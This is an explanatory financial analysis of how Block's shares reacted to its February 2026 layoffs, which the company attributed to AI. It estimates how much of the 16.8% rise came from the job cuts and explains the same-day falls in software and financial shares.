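# The stock market's reaction to Block's AI layoffs of February 2026

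## What Block announced, and how share prices respond to news

On 26 February 2026 the American payments company Block said that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,200 jobs because artificial intelligence (AI) tools let a smaller team do more. Its shares rose by more than 20% that evening and closed 16.8% higher the next day. Large American companies had announced many job cuts that winter, but Block stood out because its head, Jack Dorsey, explicitly named AI as the reason while the company's profits were growing. *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block* (Kurtenbach, 2026) quotes the market commentator Stephen Innes on the contrast with other big employers, some of which had played down any link between their cuts and AI.

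The jump in the share price raised the question of whether investors reward job cuts that a company blames on AI, and whether such a reward tempts other companies to blame AI too, whatever their real reasons. Tech Brew's *The headcount hard reset* (2026), published the day after the announcement, said Dorsey had handed other chief executives "a template and a cover story". The economist Anton Korinek told Angelo (2026), in *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*, that competition might push other firms to make cuts too once a few had started. An outsider will often struggle to tell whether a firm is copying the cuts or only the explanation.

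An AI-attributed layoff is a job cut that a company attributes wholly or partly to its use of AI, whether or not that is the true cause. AI washing here means blaming AI for job cuts that a company makes for other reasons. Investors learn the company's explanation on the day it announces the cuts, but they usually cannot tell whether it is true. In Block's case, commentators disagreed about that from the start.

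### The company and its announcement

Dorsey, who also co-founded Twitter, started Block with partners in 2009 under the name Square. He chairs the board, owns about a tenth of the company and runs it under the title "Block Head". Square is now the name of one of Block's two main businesses, which supplies shops, restaurants and other small firms with card payments, checkout software and loans. More than 4.5 million sellers used it in 2025, according to Block's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the US securities regulator. The other main business is Cash App, a phone app that Americans use to send, spend, borrow and invest money. It had 59 million monthly active accounts at the end of 2025.

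Block asks investors to judge its growth by gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct cost of what a company sells. It does so largely because its bitcoin business brings in a lot of revenue but little gross profit. According to Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, that business took in $1.98 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and had direct costs of $1.86 billion, leaving $118 million of gross profit. Block's total revenue that quarter grew less than 4% from a year earlier, while its total gross profit grew 24% to $2.87 billion.

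Dorsey also told shareholders about the cuts in that letter, which went out with the fourth-quarter results. Block had 10,205 full-time employees at the end of December, 2,472 of them outside the United States, and Dorsey wrote that the number would fall to just under 6,000. He called this "nearly half", but it comes to about 41%. In its *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed companies file to report events important to investors, Block put the reduction at "more than 40%" and estimated the cost at $450 million to $500 million, mostly for severance pay, benefits and the early vesting of employees' shares. That is between $105,000 and $120,000 per lost job. Block expected to book most of the cost in the first quarter of 2026 and to substantially complete the plan by the end of June.

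In the letter to shareholders, Dorsey argued that AI tools had transformed the work of creating and managing a business. He said a much smaller team using the tools that Block was building could do more, and do it better. In a note to staff, which he also posted on X as @jack, he denied that the company was in trouble and said he could either cut gradually over months or years or cut once. He wrote that he chose to cut once because repeated rounds destroy morale and trust, and conceded that Block might have picked some of the wrong roles. Amrita Ahuja, Block's finance and operating chief, said in the prepared remarks for the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Earnings Call* that production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September.

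Block used blander language in its formal notice to the regulator, describing a plan to "better align our organizational structure with our operating model and strategic priorities". It mentioned AI only in the list of risks and the attached letter, not in the legal paragraph about the cuts.

Dorsey also said that most companies were already late, and predicted that by the end of February 2027 the majority would "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes". His prediction made the announcement significant beyond Block, since it gave investors reason to ask which other companies could cut staff on the same scale. In August, Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that Dorsey still thought other businesses could replicate the strategy.

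### How news enters a share price

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, and investors pay for it according to what they expect those profits to be. In a simple textbook version,

price = sum over future years *t* of (expected profit per share in year *t*) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

where *r* is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share. Profits far in the future count for less, but there are a great many of them. If *r* is 10%, a saving of $1 per share that recurs every year for ever adds $10 to the price, while a cost of $1 that a company pays once, now, takes off only $1.

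This is why investors may give little weight to the cost of a layoff. Block had about 599 million shares, so its charge of up to $500 million came to roughly 80 cents a share before tax, against a closing price of $54.53 on the afternoon of the announcement. The savings in wages would recur, but they are worth having only if the company can keep its customers and keep improving its products with fewer staff. Firms that cut jobs often have falling sales, so investors have to judge what a layoff implies about future revenue as well as costs. A chief executive who attributes the cuts to AI is in effect telling them that revenue will hold up because software will do the work. If investors believe this, the explanation alone can raise the share price.

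Only the part of the news that investors did not already expect should move the price. The usual measure of their expectations is the consensus, the average of the forecasts that analysts at banks and research firms publish. This measure is inexact because data providers poll different analysts. SiliconANGLE's *Block rallies after Dorsey slashes 40% of workforce in AI-native reset* (2026) compared Block's adjusted earnings of 65 cents a share with a consensus of 64 cents and reported that the company had beaten expectations. Kollmann (2026), in *Block Plans To Replace Nearly Half Its Workforce with AI*, used another provider's figures and called the same 65 cents "in line". Both reported that revenue was slightly below the consensus. By either provider's figures, the surprise in the past quarter's results was small.

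Results describe a quarter that is already over, and investors often care more about guidance, a company's published forecast of its results. They also compare guidance with the consensus for the same period. Block raised its 2026 guidance in the letter that announced the cuts. Part of that guidance was for adjusted operating income, Block's own measure of operating profit, which excludes restructuring charges and some other items. Adjusted operating income therefore reflects the wages saved by a layoff but not the restructuring charge for it.

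Investors also change their minds about how much to pay for a given profit. The price-earnings ratio measures this by dividing the share price by yearly earnings per share. At $54.53, Block's shares traded at about 26 times its 2025 earnings of $2.10 a share, or 23 times its adjusted earnings of $2.37. Since the share price equals earnings multiplied by the ratio, it can rise only if earnings, the ratio or both rise. If investors come to expect 10% more profit and will pay 5% more for each dollar of it, the price rises by 15.5% (1.10 × 1.05 = 1.155). A higher ratio usually means that investors expect faster growth in later years or see less risk in that growth, and a story about AI could plausibly affect both.

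The New York Stock Exchange's regular session ends at 4 p.m. Eastern time, and American companies tend to publish their results just afterwards, so the first reaction comes in after-hours electronic trading. Few people trade then, so a modest order can move the price a lot, and some of the movement may disappear by the next day. Kollmann reported a rally in Block's shares at 4:39 p.m., before the company's conference call began at 5 p.m. The earliest buyers were reacting to the written documents and the headlines, before Dorsey or Ahuja had taken questions from analysts. The close of the next regular session is a better guide to what investors made of the news, because many more of them have traded by then.

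### Abnormal returns and event studies

A share can also rise because the whole market is rising. To remove that influence, researchers calculate an abnormal return. Its simplest form is

abnormal return = share's return − market's return

where a return is the percentage change in value over the period, and a broad index such as the S&P 500 stands in for the market. If a share gains 6% on a day when the index gains 2%, its abnormal return is 4%.

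Some shares habitually swing more than the market does, and a more careful version allows for it. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula:

abnormal return = share's return − (α + β × market's return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its average daily return apart from the market's influence. The researcher estimates both by regression on about a year of daily returns, stopping two days before the event so that the event does not affect the estimates. With a β of 1.5 and an α of zero, the share in the example would be expected to gain 3% that day, so its abnormal return falls from 4% to 3%. This refinement makes little practical difference for a jump as large as Block's, but it matters a good deal when the effect is only about a percentage point.

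An event study applies this calculation to many similar announcements and averages the results. The researcher lines the companies up by announcement day rather than calendar date and takes the mean abnormal return on that day; adding the means over several days gives a cumulative figure. One company may win a contract on the day it announces layoffs and another may lose a lawsuit, but over enough companies such events should roughly cancel out. If a typical share moves by 3% a day for reasons of its own, the average over 100 unrelated announcements will vary by only about 0.3%, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. It shrinks more slowly if many of the announcements fall in the same few weeks and the same industry, as AI-attributed layoffs may well do. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* also recommends pulling the most extreme returns in to a cut-off so that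 no single firm dominates the average, which would reduce a jump like Block's.

The method assumes that investors are rational. In *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, a standard account, MacKinlay (1997) explains that prices in a rational marketplace will reflect an event's effect immediately, so a researcher can measure the effect from prices in the days around the event. This is only approximately right. Evidence going back to the late 1960s shows that after surprisingly good or bad results, share prices tend to keep drifting in the same direction for weeks.

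A deeper problem is that event studies may not isolate cause. These studies are common in finance, and *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (2025) counts 305 articles in two leading journals that refer to such methods between 2010 and 2025. The paper argues that the usual estimates of abnormal returns converge on the true causal effect only under particular conditions, however much data the researcher collects. Layoff announcements could easily fail to meet those conditions. If companies habitually announce job cuts along with their quarterly results, and choose to do so when they also have a good forecast to publish, the good forecasts will not cancel out across firms. They will raise the average abnormal return, and the increase will look like a reward for cutting jobs.

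Block's layoffs are a single case, so there are no other announcements to average with it. We can still calculate Block's abnormal return for 27 February 2026, and it is far too large to be ordinary daily variation in the share price. But it reflects everything investors learned between one close and the next: the quarter's results, the new guidance, the job cuts, and Dorsey's claim about AI. The guidance itself partly reflected the cuts, since Ahuja told analysts that it took the smaller cost base into account. To isolate the effect of the cuts, we would need to know how the shares of an otherwise identical company traded after the same quarter with no layoffs. Isolating the effect of blaming AI would require a comparison with a company that also dismissed the same 4,000 people but gave a different reason.

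## How much Block's shares rose, and how much of the rise the job cuts explain

Block's shares closed at $54.53 on Thursday 26 February and at $63.70 on Friday 27 February, a gain of $9.17, or 16.8%. Kurtenbach gives a price of nearly $69 in after-hours trading on Thursday, about 26% above that day's close. By Friday's close, the shares had lost more than a third of that after-hours gain.

Most of the percentages journalists published come from that evening or the following morning. Saini and Basil of Reuters put the after-hours rise at 25%, and SiliconANGLE, updating its story shortly after 5 p.m., put it at more than 23%. Capital Brief's *Block to cut workforce by more than 4,000, citing AI* gives a price of $67.05, up nearly 23%. Before trading opened on Friday, Kurtenbach reported a gain of more than 20%, while RTTNews' *Block Stock Climbs On Positive Outlook, Over 4,000 Job Cuts* gives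 $64.50, up about 18%. The figures differ because the reporters quoted the latest trade at different times in a thin market, and the price was falling for much of that period. The 16.8% rise is the better figure for most purposes because it comes from the close of a full session.

Capital Brief reported that Block's Australian-listed shares rose 28.2% on Friday morning in Sydney. The time difference explains most of the gap between this rise and the 23% after-hours jump in New York. The Australian market had closed before Thursday's New York session, in which Block's shares gained 5% before the announcement. Friday's rise in Sydney therefore reflected both gains, which compound to about 29% (1.05 × 1.23 = 1.29).

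Block's shares gained about 23% in the two days after Wednesday's close, but the first 5% came on Thursday, before investors had seen the results or learned of the job cuts. That 5% is part of the reaction only if some of Thursday's buyers had guessed what was coming, which we can't tell from the price alone.

The shares also started from a low level. They had lost more than 16% over the previous year and 76% over five years, according to Axios' *Dorsey's radical workforce reset may embolden CEOs* (2026). At $63.70, they were still about 23% below their 12-month high of $83.

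The S&P 500 fell 0.4% on 27 February, according to Briefing.com's market report for the day, *Stocks finish week on lower note as software disruption intensifies* (2026). The simple abnormal return is therefore

16.8% − (−0.4%) = 17.2%

Adjusted for the market's movement, Block's rise was 17.7% if its shares usually swing twice as much as the market. Compared with financial shares, which lost 2.0% that day, Block's shares gained 18.8%. By either measure, the market's movement explains none of the rise. With about 599 million shares outstanding, the $9.17 increase in the share price added roughly $5.5 billion to the company's value.

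### The other news in the same letter

Dorsey opened the shareholder letter with the job cuts, and SiliconANGLE's reporter thought investors were ignoring the figures that followed. That is probably true of the past quarter's results, which contained few surprises. Net profit had dropped to 19 cents a share from $3.05 a year earlier, partly because Block's own bitcoin had lost value, and buyers evidently disregarded the drop.

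Block forecast 2026 gross profit of $12.2 billion, up 18%, and adjusted operating income of $3.2 billion, up 54%. It also forecast adjusted earnings of $3.66 a share, up 54% and above the consensus of $3.22 reported by SiliconANGLE. Raghunath (2026), in *Block Stock Skyrockets as Jack Dorsey Announces Layoffs for Half the Company*, gives the same consensus and calls the full-year guidance "the real headline".

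Much of what follows depends on the $3.22 consensus, which is consistent with two other figures. Block had set a target of $3.20 in November, and analysts rarely stray far from a company's own target so soon after it is published. Morgan Stanley's analyst had been forecasting $3.19. The consensus could still easily differ by a few cents from one data provider to another.

Block's first-quarter guidance was more mixed relative to forecasts. It was above the consensus figures for gross profit and operating income in Bitcoin Magazine's *Block (XYZ) Surges 25% After Slashing Workforce by Over 40%*. But its guidance of 67 cents for earnings per share was below the average forecast of 69 cents that Fintool, a financial data service, listed before the results came out.

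| Forecast | Consensus | Block's guidance | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 adjusted earnings per share | $3.22 | $3.66 | +13.7% |
| First-quarter gross profit | $2.72 billion | $2.80 billion | +2.9% |
| First-quarter adjusted operating income | $574 million | $600 million | +4.5% |
| First-quarter adjusted earnings per share | $0.69 | $0.67 | −2.9% |

The big surprise was therefore in the full year, and most of it had to come after March. That matches Ahuja's timetable for the job cuts. On Block's earnings call, she said that first-quarter guidance included only a modest benefit from the cuts, that they would matter more in the second quarter, and that their full effect would come in the second half. She expected the second half to bring in just under 60% of the year's adjusted operating income.

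Block's business was also growing faster. Cash App's gross profit grew 33% in the fourth quarter, up from 24% in the third. Payments through Square grew about 10% in the fourth quarter and over 12% in the new quarter up to 24 February. Investors could have raised their forecasts for Block on these figures even if there had been no layoffs.

Share buybacks probably contributed little to the rise. When a company buys back its own shares, it divides its profit among fewer of them, which raises earnings per share. Block spent $2.3 billion on buybacks in 2025, including $790 million in the fourth quarter. Zacks, an investment research firm, puts the amount still available for buybacks at the end of December at $5.3 billion, about 16% of Block's market value on 26 February. But Block (2025) had announced a $5 billion increase in the programme on 19 November, three months before the cuts, so investors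 already knew about nearly all of that money.

### Higher profit or a higher price-earnings ratio

We can split the rise into a part that matches higher forecast earnings and a part that matches a higher price-earnings ratio. Before the announcement investors had the consensus to go on, and afterwards they had Block's guidance:

before: $54.53 = $3.22 × 16.9

after: $63.70 = $3.66 × 17.4

Forecast earnings rose by 13.7% and the ratio by 2.8%, which together give the 16.8% rise in the share price (1.137 × 1.028). If the ratio had not changed, the shares would have closed at about $61.98. So $7.45 of the $9.17 rise, or roughly four fifths, matches the higher earnings forecast, and the other $1.72 matches the higher ratio.

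At the after-hours peak of nearly $69, the ratio was almost 19, and by the same calculation the profit forecast accounts for only about half of the rise. The guidance did not change overnight, so the shares' fall from the peak to Friday's close came entirely from a lower ratio, as few investors were still willing to pay for more than the 2026 forecast.

The four-fifths figure is rough. If the true consensus was three cents lower, the share of the rise that matches higher profit increases to about 88%, and if it was three cents higher, the share falls to 75%. Comparing analysts' forecasts with a company's guidance is also uneven, because companies often issue guidance they expect to beat. Saini and Basil noted that Block described its outlook as "prudent". If investors expected more than $3.66, the share price was less than 17.4 times the profit they expected, and that ratio may not have risen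 at all. Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast by 19%, from $3.19 to $3.81, which is more than the share price rose.

Even a small change in the ratio can be informative. If investors had thought the guidance unrealistic, they would have paid a lower multiple of it. Instead, after learning that Block intended to dismiss two in five of its employees and grow faster than it had planned in November, they valued each dollar of promised profit at least as highly as before, even though financial shares in general fell that day.

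The $3.66 includes the savings from the cuts, though, so the division into four fifths and one fifth does not separate the effect of the business from the effect of the cuts or AI. Block's own statements don't help much in separating them. In its shareholder letter, Block attributed the higher guidance to "the strength we are seeing across our business". On the call, Ahuja attributed the increase in operating income to the "change in cost structure", combined with the investments that Block planned to make.

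### How much of the higher profit came from the cuts

Block's previous forecast is a starting point for estimating how much of the rise the job cuts explain. At the company's investor day in November, Ahuja (2025) gave preliminary targets for 2026 in *Our Financial Outlook*. They cover the same year and measures as the February guidance, but she set them three months before Block announced the cuts.

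| 2026 forecast | November 2025 | February 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gross profit | $11.98 billion | $12.20 billion | +$0.22 billion (1.8%) |
| Adjusted operating income | $2.70 billion | $3.20 billion | +$0.50 billion (18.5%) |
| Adjusted earnings per share | $3.20 | $3.66 | +$0.46 (14.4%) |

Gross profit hardly moved. More than half of its increase was simply a better starting point, since Block had expected $10.24 billion of gross profit for 2025 and earned $10.36 billion. Operating income rose by more than twice as many dollars. (Earnings per share rose by a smaller percentage than operating income because interest and tax come off in between, and Ahuja expected a slightly larger interest bill than she had in the autumn.)

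The difference between Block's gross profit and its adjusted operating income is what it spends on salaries, share awards, marketing, loan losses and other operating costs. In November Block planned to spend $9.28 billion on these in 2026, and by February it had lowered the plan to $9.00 billion. On these figures, lower costs account for at least $280 million, or 56%, of the extra $500 million of operating income. The savings would have to be larger if earning the additional gross profit also added costs.

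The true share is almost certainly higher, because extra business brings extra costs. Much of Block's recent growth has come from short-term consumer loans, and the company counts expected losses on them as an operating cost, which is not deducted from gross profit. In her November slides, Ahuja put the gross profit on a typical $100 Cash App loan at $5 and the recurring costs at $3, which leaves $2, or 40% of the gross profit. Her plan for the whole company was similar, with gross profit rising by $1.74 billion between 2025 and 2026 and operating income by $0.64 billion, or about 37% as much.

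If 37% of the extra $220 million became operating income, the business contributed about $81 million, and lower costs contributed the other $419 million:

savings' share = ($500 million − 0.37 × $220 million) ÷ $500 million ≈ 84%

With Block's average margin in the November plan, 22.5%, in place of the 37%, the share comes to 90%.

The first-quarter guidance offers a rough check because it includes little of the savings. Block forecast first-quarter operating income 4.5% above the consensus. If the business had beaten the November target by the same 4.5% over the whole year, operating income would have been about $2.82 billion. The cuts would then have to account for the remaining $380 million, about three quarters of the increase. One quarter is a poor guide to four, but the result is close to the earlier estimate.

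Lower costs account for about 84% of the increase in forecast profit, and that increase corresponds to $7.45 of the $9.17 rise in the share price. Lower costs therefore explain about $6.20 of the rise, or two thirds. With the minimum figure of 56%, they explain $4.20, or a little under half. The remaining $1.72 comes from the higher ratio, which could be due to the cuts, the faster growth at Cash App and Square, or the story about AI. There is no way to tell which from these numbers. The calculation also assumes that analysts' forecasts in late February were similar to Block's November plan, which was true for earnings per share.

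So the job cuts probably explain most of the rise. There are several reasons not to be more exact than that.

The $419 million savings estimate is a net figure. Ahuja said Block would put some of the money into new investment, and the guidance shows only what is left. If Block did so, the wages saved must be more than $419 million. The estimate could also include savings unrelated to the 4,000 jobs.

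In early February, Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) reported smaller cuts in *Dorsey's Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push*, so the share price, and perhaps the consensus, may already have reflected up to a quarter of the eventual job losses.

The most important complication is that the 2026 figures include less than a full year of savings, while shareholders also benefit from the savings in every later year. If the cuts have half their effect in the second quarter and their full effect in the third and fourth, $419 million equals two and a half quarters of full savings, ignoring the small benefit in the first quarter. A full year of savings would then be about $670 million, or about 84 cents a share after tax at 25%, in line with the rate Ahuja gave.

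A permanent saving of 84 cents a share each year is worth $8.40 if it never grows and investors want a return of 10%. Subtracting the one-off cost of the layoffs, which is up to 80 cents, leaves about $7.60. If the saving grows along with the rest of Block's profit, it should be valued at the same price-earnings ratio as the rest, which makes it worth about $14. The actual rise of $9.17 lies between the two. These are rough estimates, and a different guess about the second quarter would change them, but they suggest that the rise was about what one would expect if investors simply believed in the savings and paid no premium for Block being an AI company.

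AI could still have affected the price. The savings are worth $7.60 or $14 only if Block can lose 40% of its staff and still reach $12.2 billion of gross profit. Investors would ordinarily lower their revenue forecasts after a cut of that size, but Dorsey's explanation gave them a reason not to. The closing price does not show how much that explanation mattered. If investors accepted it, the effect of the AI story is mostly included in the earnings forecast and cannot be separated from the effect of the cuts themselves. If they would have trusted Ahuja's guidance whatever the reason given for the layoffs, the AI story added very little.

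### What analysts thought investors were paying for

Saini and Basil report that on the evening of the announcement, analysts at the bank Truist told clients the stock was probably surging on hopes of better-than-expected margins in 2026. Block's guidance supports this explanation, since it put adjusted operating income at 26% of gross profit, up from the 22.5% implied by the November plan. Kurtenbach also reports that analysts attributed the buying to the promise of higher profitability and efficiency.

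Evercore ISI, an investment bank's research arm, called the layoffs "a seminal moment" in the AI era. Its note was about how AI might reshape companies in general, so an investor could agree with it without knowing what Block was worth.

Morgan Stanley's analyst James Faucette made the most bullish revision and upgraded the shares to a buy. A market report carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, gives his numbers. He raised his forecast for earnings per share from $3.19 to $3.81 for 2026 and from $4.10 to $5.19 for 2027. He also raised his price target, an estimate of where the shares should trade in about a year, from $72 to $93.

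Nearly all of the 29% increase in Faucette's price target comes from higher expected profit, since the old target was 17.6 times forecast earnings for 2027 and the new one is 17.9 times. Faucette raised the 2027 earnings forecast by 27%, much more than the 2026 forecast, which makes sense if the savings run for only part of 2026. If the market had adopted Faucette's 2027 forecasts and kept its old ratio of price to earnings, Block's shares would have risen to about $69. That is roughly where they peaked on Thursday evening, though this may well be a coincidence. By Friday's close, investors as a group were pricing in a smaller increase in profit than Faucette expected from the cuts.

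Other banks moved less. Sheldon (2026), writing for Leverage Shares, a company that sells exchange-traded products, lists four more changes in price targets:

- HSBC, from $70 to $77
- Cantor Fitzgerald, from $70 to $78
- TD Cowen, from $91 to $95
- BofA Securities, from $75 to $86

The four price targets rose by an average of $7.50, somewhat less than the $9.17 rise in the shares. The increases ranged from 4% to 15%, all smaller than the percentage rise in the share price. Price targets are weak evidence of what a company is worth, because analysts often adjust them after the price has moved, and all four had already been well above the share price before it jumped. Still, the increases suggest that most of these analysts expected the cuts to improve profit solidly but not to transform the company.

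## Why software and financial shares fell on the same day

Block's shares rose 16.8% on 27 February. Only two of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell that day, technology by 2.2% and financials by 2.0%, according to *Stocks finish week on lower note as software disruption intensifies*. Associated Press' *U.S. stocks sink and oil prices rise* (2026) describes investors selling software companies and other businesses that AI-powered competitors might replace, and cites Block's job cuts as a possible sign of what AI could do.

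| Share or index | Change at the close, 27 February |
| --- | --- |
| iShares software fund | −1.3% |
| Salesforce (customer-management software) | −2.3% |
| Technology sector | −2.2% |
| Nvidia (AI chips) | −4.2% |
| Financial sector | −2.0% |
| Blue Owl Capital | −6% |
| Goldman Sachs | −7.4% |
| Apollo Global Management | −8.6% |

Apollo and Blue Owl are investment firms that lend money directly to companies, as a bank would. Investors call this business private credit, and software companies are among its biggest borrowers.

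Some articles report larger falls for software because journalists wrote them while the market was open. The San Mateo Daily Journal published an early version of the Associated Press story that put the software fund's loss at 2.5% and Salesforce's at 4%. A later version in the same paper put the losses at 1.9% and 3.4%, and both shrank further before the close.

The technology sector's 2.2% fall is also a poor measure of how software shares did. The software fund and the main index of chipmakers both fell by less, so a few very large companies, including Nvidia, probably pulled the sector down. The software fund's 1.3% fall is the better measure, and it was only 0.9 percentage points larger than the S&P 500's.

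### How one company's savings become another's loss

Many business software companies charge a yearly fee for each employee who uses their product. A customer that cuts staff saves wages and also cancels licences. CitriniResearch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional history of an AI-driven crash, includes a software vendor whose big clients cut 15% of their workforce and then cancel 15% of their licences.

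AI can also hurt vendors that don't charge per user, as well as those that do. If coding tools make software much cheaper to write, a rival can copy a vendor's product, or a customer can build its own. A customer may also be able to negotiate a lower price without replacing the product. In the CitriniResearch scenario, a purchasing manager gets a 30% discount after telling a vendor that he has been discussing a replacement with OpenAI.

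An example with invented numbers shows how the damage spreads. Suppose a vendor has 100 customers, each with 1,000 employees, and charges $1,000 per employee a year. Its annual revenue is $100 million and its costs are $75 million. A private-equity firm, which buys whole companies largely with borrowed money, owns the vendor and had it borrow $150 million at 10% interest. Investors value such companies at 12 times operating profit.

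Now 25 of the customers use AI to cut 40% of their staff, so the vendor loses 10,000 licences. Later, it also has to give every customer a 10% discount to stop them from switching.

| Invented example, $ million | Before | After the job cuts | After the discount too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Costs | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Operating profit | 25 | 15 | 6 |
| Interest due | 15 | 15 | 15 |
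| Value of the company | 300 | 180 | 72 |
| Owner's stake | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| Value of the loan | 150 | 150 | 72 |

At $100,000 in wages per lost job, the 25 customers save $1 billion a year. The vendor loses only $10 million of revenue, but that equals 40% of its profit and wipes out four fifths of the owner's stake. The lender loses nothing at first, but after the discount the vendor can't pay its interest, and the loan is worth less than half the amount lent.

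The example overstates the vendor's likely losses, since the vendor could cut its own staff, raise the price per user or charge for usage instead. Multi-year contracts would also delay the losses. But the example shows why news that helps employers can hurt their suppliers, and why shareholders in a lender might worry before any borrower has missed a payment.

The Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks, estimated in *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) that private-credit loans to subscription software companies grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion by the end of 2025. That was 19% of all direct loans. Lenders liked these borrowers because their customers rarely cancelled. Wirz and Pitcher (2026) report in *AI Disruption Fears Roil Software Industry, and the Stock Market* that Blue Owl in particular promoted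 loans based on a borrower's recurring revenue, on the theory that the borrower's customers would find it too much trouble to switch systems.

Block's own cuts were far too small to matter directly to software vendors. If a vendor charged $1,000 a year per user, losing 4,000 users at Block would reduce its annual revenue by $4 million. If investors sold software shares because of Block, they must have been thinking about the other companies that might make similar cuts. Dorsey had predicted that most companies would do so within a year.

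### The selling before Block's announcement

Investors had already been selling software shares for about four weeks. On 30 January, the AI company Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, an AI agent for office work. The plug-ins automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). On 3 February, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% during trading. That week, Nolan reported in *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (2026) that investors feared such tools would make ordinary subscription software obsolete.

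The selling then spread well beyond software, even to trucking logistics. *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt. On 23 February, IBM's shares fell 13.1%. *Stock Market Update*, Briefing.com's report for that day, links the fall to news that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many large organisations still rely on. The private-equity firms KKR and Ares Management, which have invested in software companies, lost 8.9% and 7.0%. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, lost 9.8% after Anthropic released a tool that looks for security flaws in code.

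Dow Jones' *The $1.6 Trillion Meltdown That Swept Through Software Stocks* (2026) reports that the roughly 140 companies in another software fund, run by State Street, lost a combined $1.6 trillion in market value between the start of the year and the end of February. It also reports that investors were paying about 19 times the next year's expected earnings for these companies, down from a peak of more than 47 in 2022. They were paying nearly 22 times for the S&P 500, so they now valued a dollar of profit less at a software company than at an average large company.

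CitriniResearch, a small investment research firm, published what it called "a scenario, not a prediction" on Sunday 22 February. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its peak. In the scenario, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on better AI, which lets them lay off more. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies come under pressure to cut costs too. Software companies sell fewer licences and default on their loans, and the losses spread to Apollo and Blue Owl, then to life insurers and the mortgage market.

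Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that that week's market dip may have been the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal to the piece, which Lichtenberg (2026) covered on 26 February. Block announced its cuts later that afternoon, just after the market closed.

Block's layoffs looked like the start of CitriniResearch's scenario. In that scenario, the first layoffs come in early 2026, and "Margins expanded, earnings beat, stocks rallied." Block was cutting two fifths of its staff because of AI and forecasting a higher margin, and its shares soared. According to an article carried by Webull, an online broker, some investors thought this validated CitriniResearch's warning.

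Block's announcement was weak support for the scenario, because almost anyone would expect a company's margin to rise when it stops paying 4,000 people and keeps its sales forecast. The frightening parts of the scenario come later, when consumers stop spending and loans go bad, and the announcement contained no evidence about either. It also didn't show that Block would spend less on other companies' software, though that was a fair guess.

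### An event study of AI-agent news

In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) tried to measure how share prices responded to news about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The study covers 31 companies in three groups. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services that maintain or modernise old computer systems. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payments companies that probably still depend on such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, and Gong used their average return as the benchmark instead of a market index.

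Gong dated the main event to 24 February, when the news about Claude and old code had spread widely. Gong used about 100 earlier trading days to estimate how each share usually moved with the benchmark, then added up the abnormal returns over several windows.

| Days included | Service vendors | Financial users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24–25 February | −0.92% | +0.26% |
| 23–25 February (main result) | −6.39% | −2.61% |
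| 19–27 February | −7.63% | −4.80% |

The standard errors of the main result are 1.40 points for the vendors and 0.57 points for the financial companies, so neither fall looks like chance. But almost all of the decline happened on 23 February, the day before the supposed event. Subtracting the first row from the second gives a fall of about 5.5 points for the vendors on that day. IBM is one of only eight vendors, so its 13.1% drop would account for about 1.6 points of this by itself.

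President Trump had also just raised a new tariff on imports to 15%, which Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, gives as a main reason for the market's fall that Monday. It was also the first trading day after the CitriniResearch scenario, which described American Express and Capital One losing business to AI. Both are among Gong's sixteen financial companies, and their shares may have fallen mostly because of the scenario rather than COBOL.

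The results fit only half of the argument about winners and losers. Shares of companies that sell work on old systems fell, as Gong expected. Companies that use those systems might have gained, because replacing them would become cheaper, but their shares fell too. In a regression across all 31 companies, vendors' returns were 2.6 points lower, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. How often a company mentioned old technology in its filings made no clear difference. Gong presents the study as exploratory.

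The benchmark matters even more here because it includes Salesforce, Adobe and Intuit, which investors were selling heavily that month. The study therefore measures how much worse other companies did than software companies, and it can't show how far AI news pushed down software shares.

The main window closed on 25 February, a day before Block's announcement, so the announcement did not contribute to the 6.39% and 2.61% falls. The longest window includes 27 February, but it also adds three other days, and shares in several banks in the sample had a separate reason to fall on the 27th.

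### The other news of 27 February

That separate reason was Market Financial Solutions (MFS), a British mortgage lender that had collapsed on Wednesday amid accusations of fraud. Its administrators feared that MFS had pledged the same assets to more than one lender. Reuters' *Wall Street hit by UK mortgage lender collapse* (2026) reports that they found only £230 million of real value behind £1.16 billion of loans. Jefferies, an American investment bank that had lent to MFS, fell nearly 10% on Friday, and the S&P 500's bank index fell 4%. Barclays, another MFS lender, lost 4.2% in London. Layoffs at a Californian payments company have no obvious connection to these losses. Free Malaysia Today's *Wall Street notches monthly declines on AI, tariff, geopolitical uncertainty* (2026) attributes the fall in financial shares to MFS and wider worries about lending standards, and mentions Block only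 as one of the day's big risers.

Apollo was also linked to MFS through an affiliate, Atlas. On Thursday afternoon, about two hours before Block's announcement, Bloomberg's *Barclays, Apollo’s Atlas Among Lenders to Failed UK Firm MFS* (2026) named Atlas as one of the lenders. Atlas put its exposure at about £400 million, or 1% of its balance sheet.

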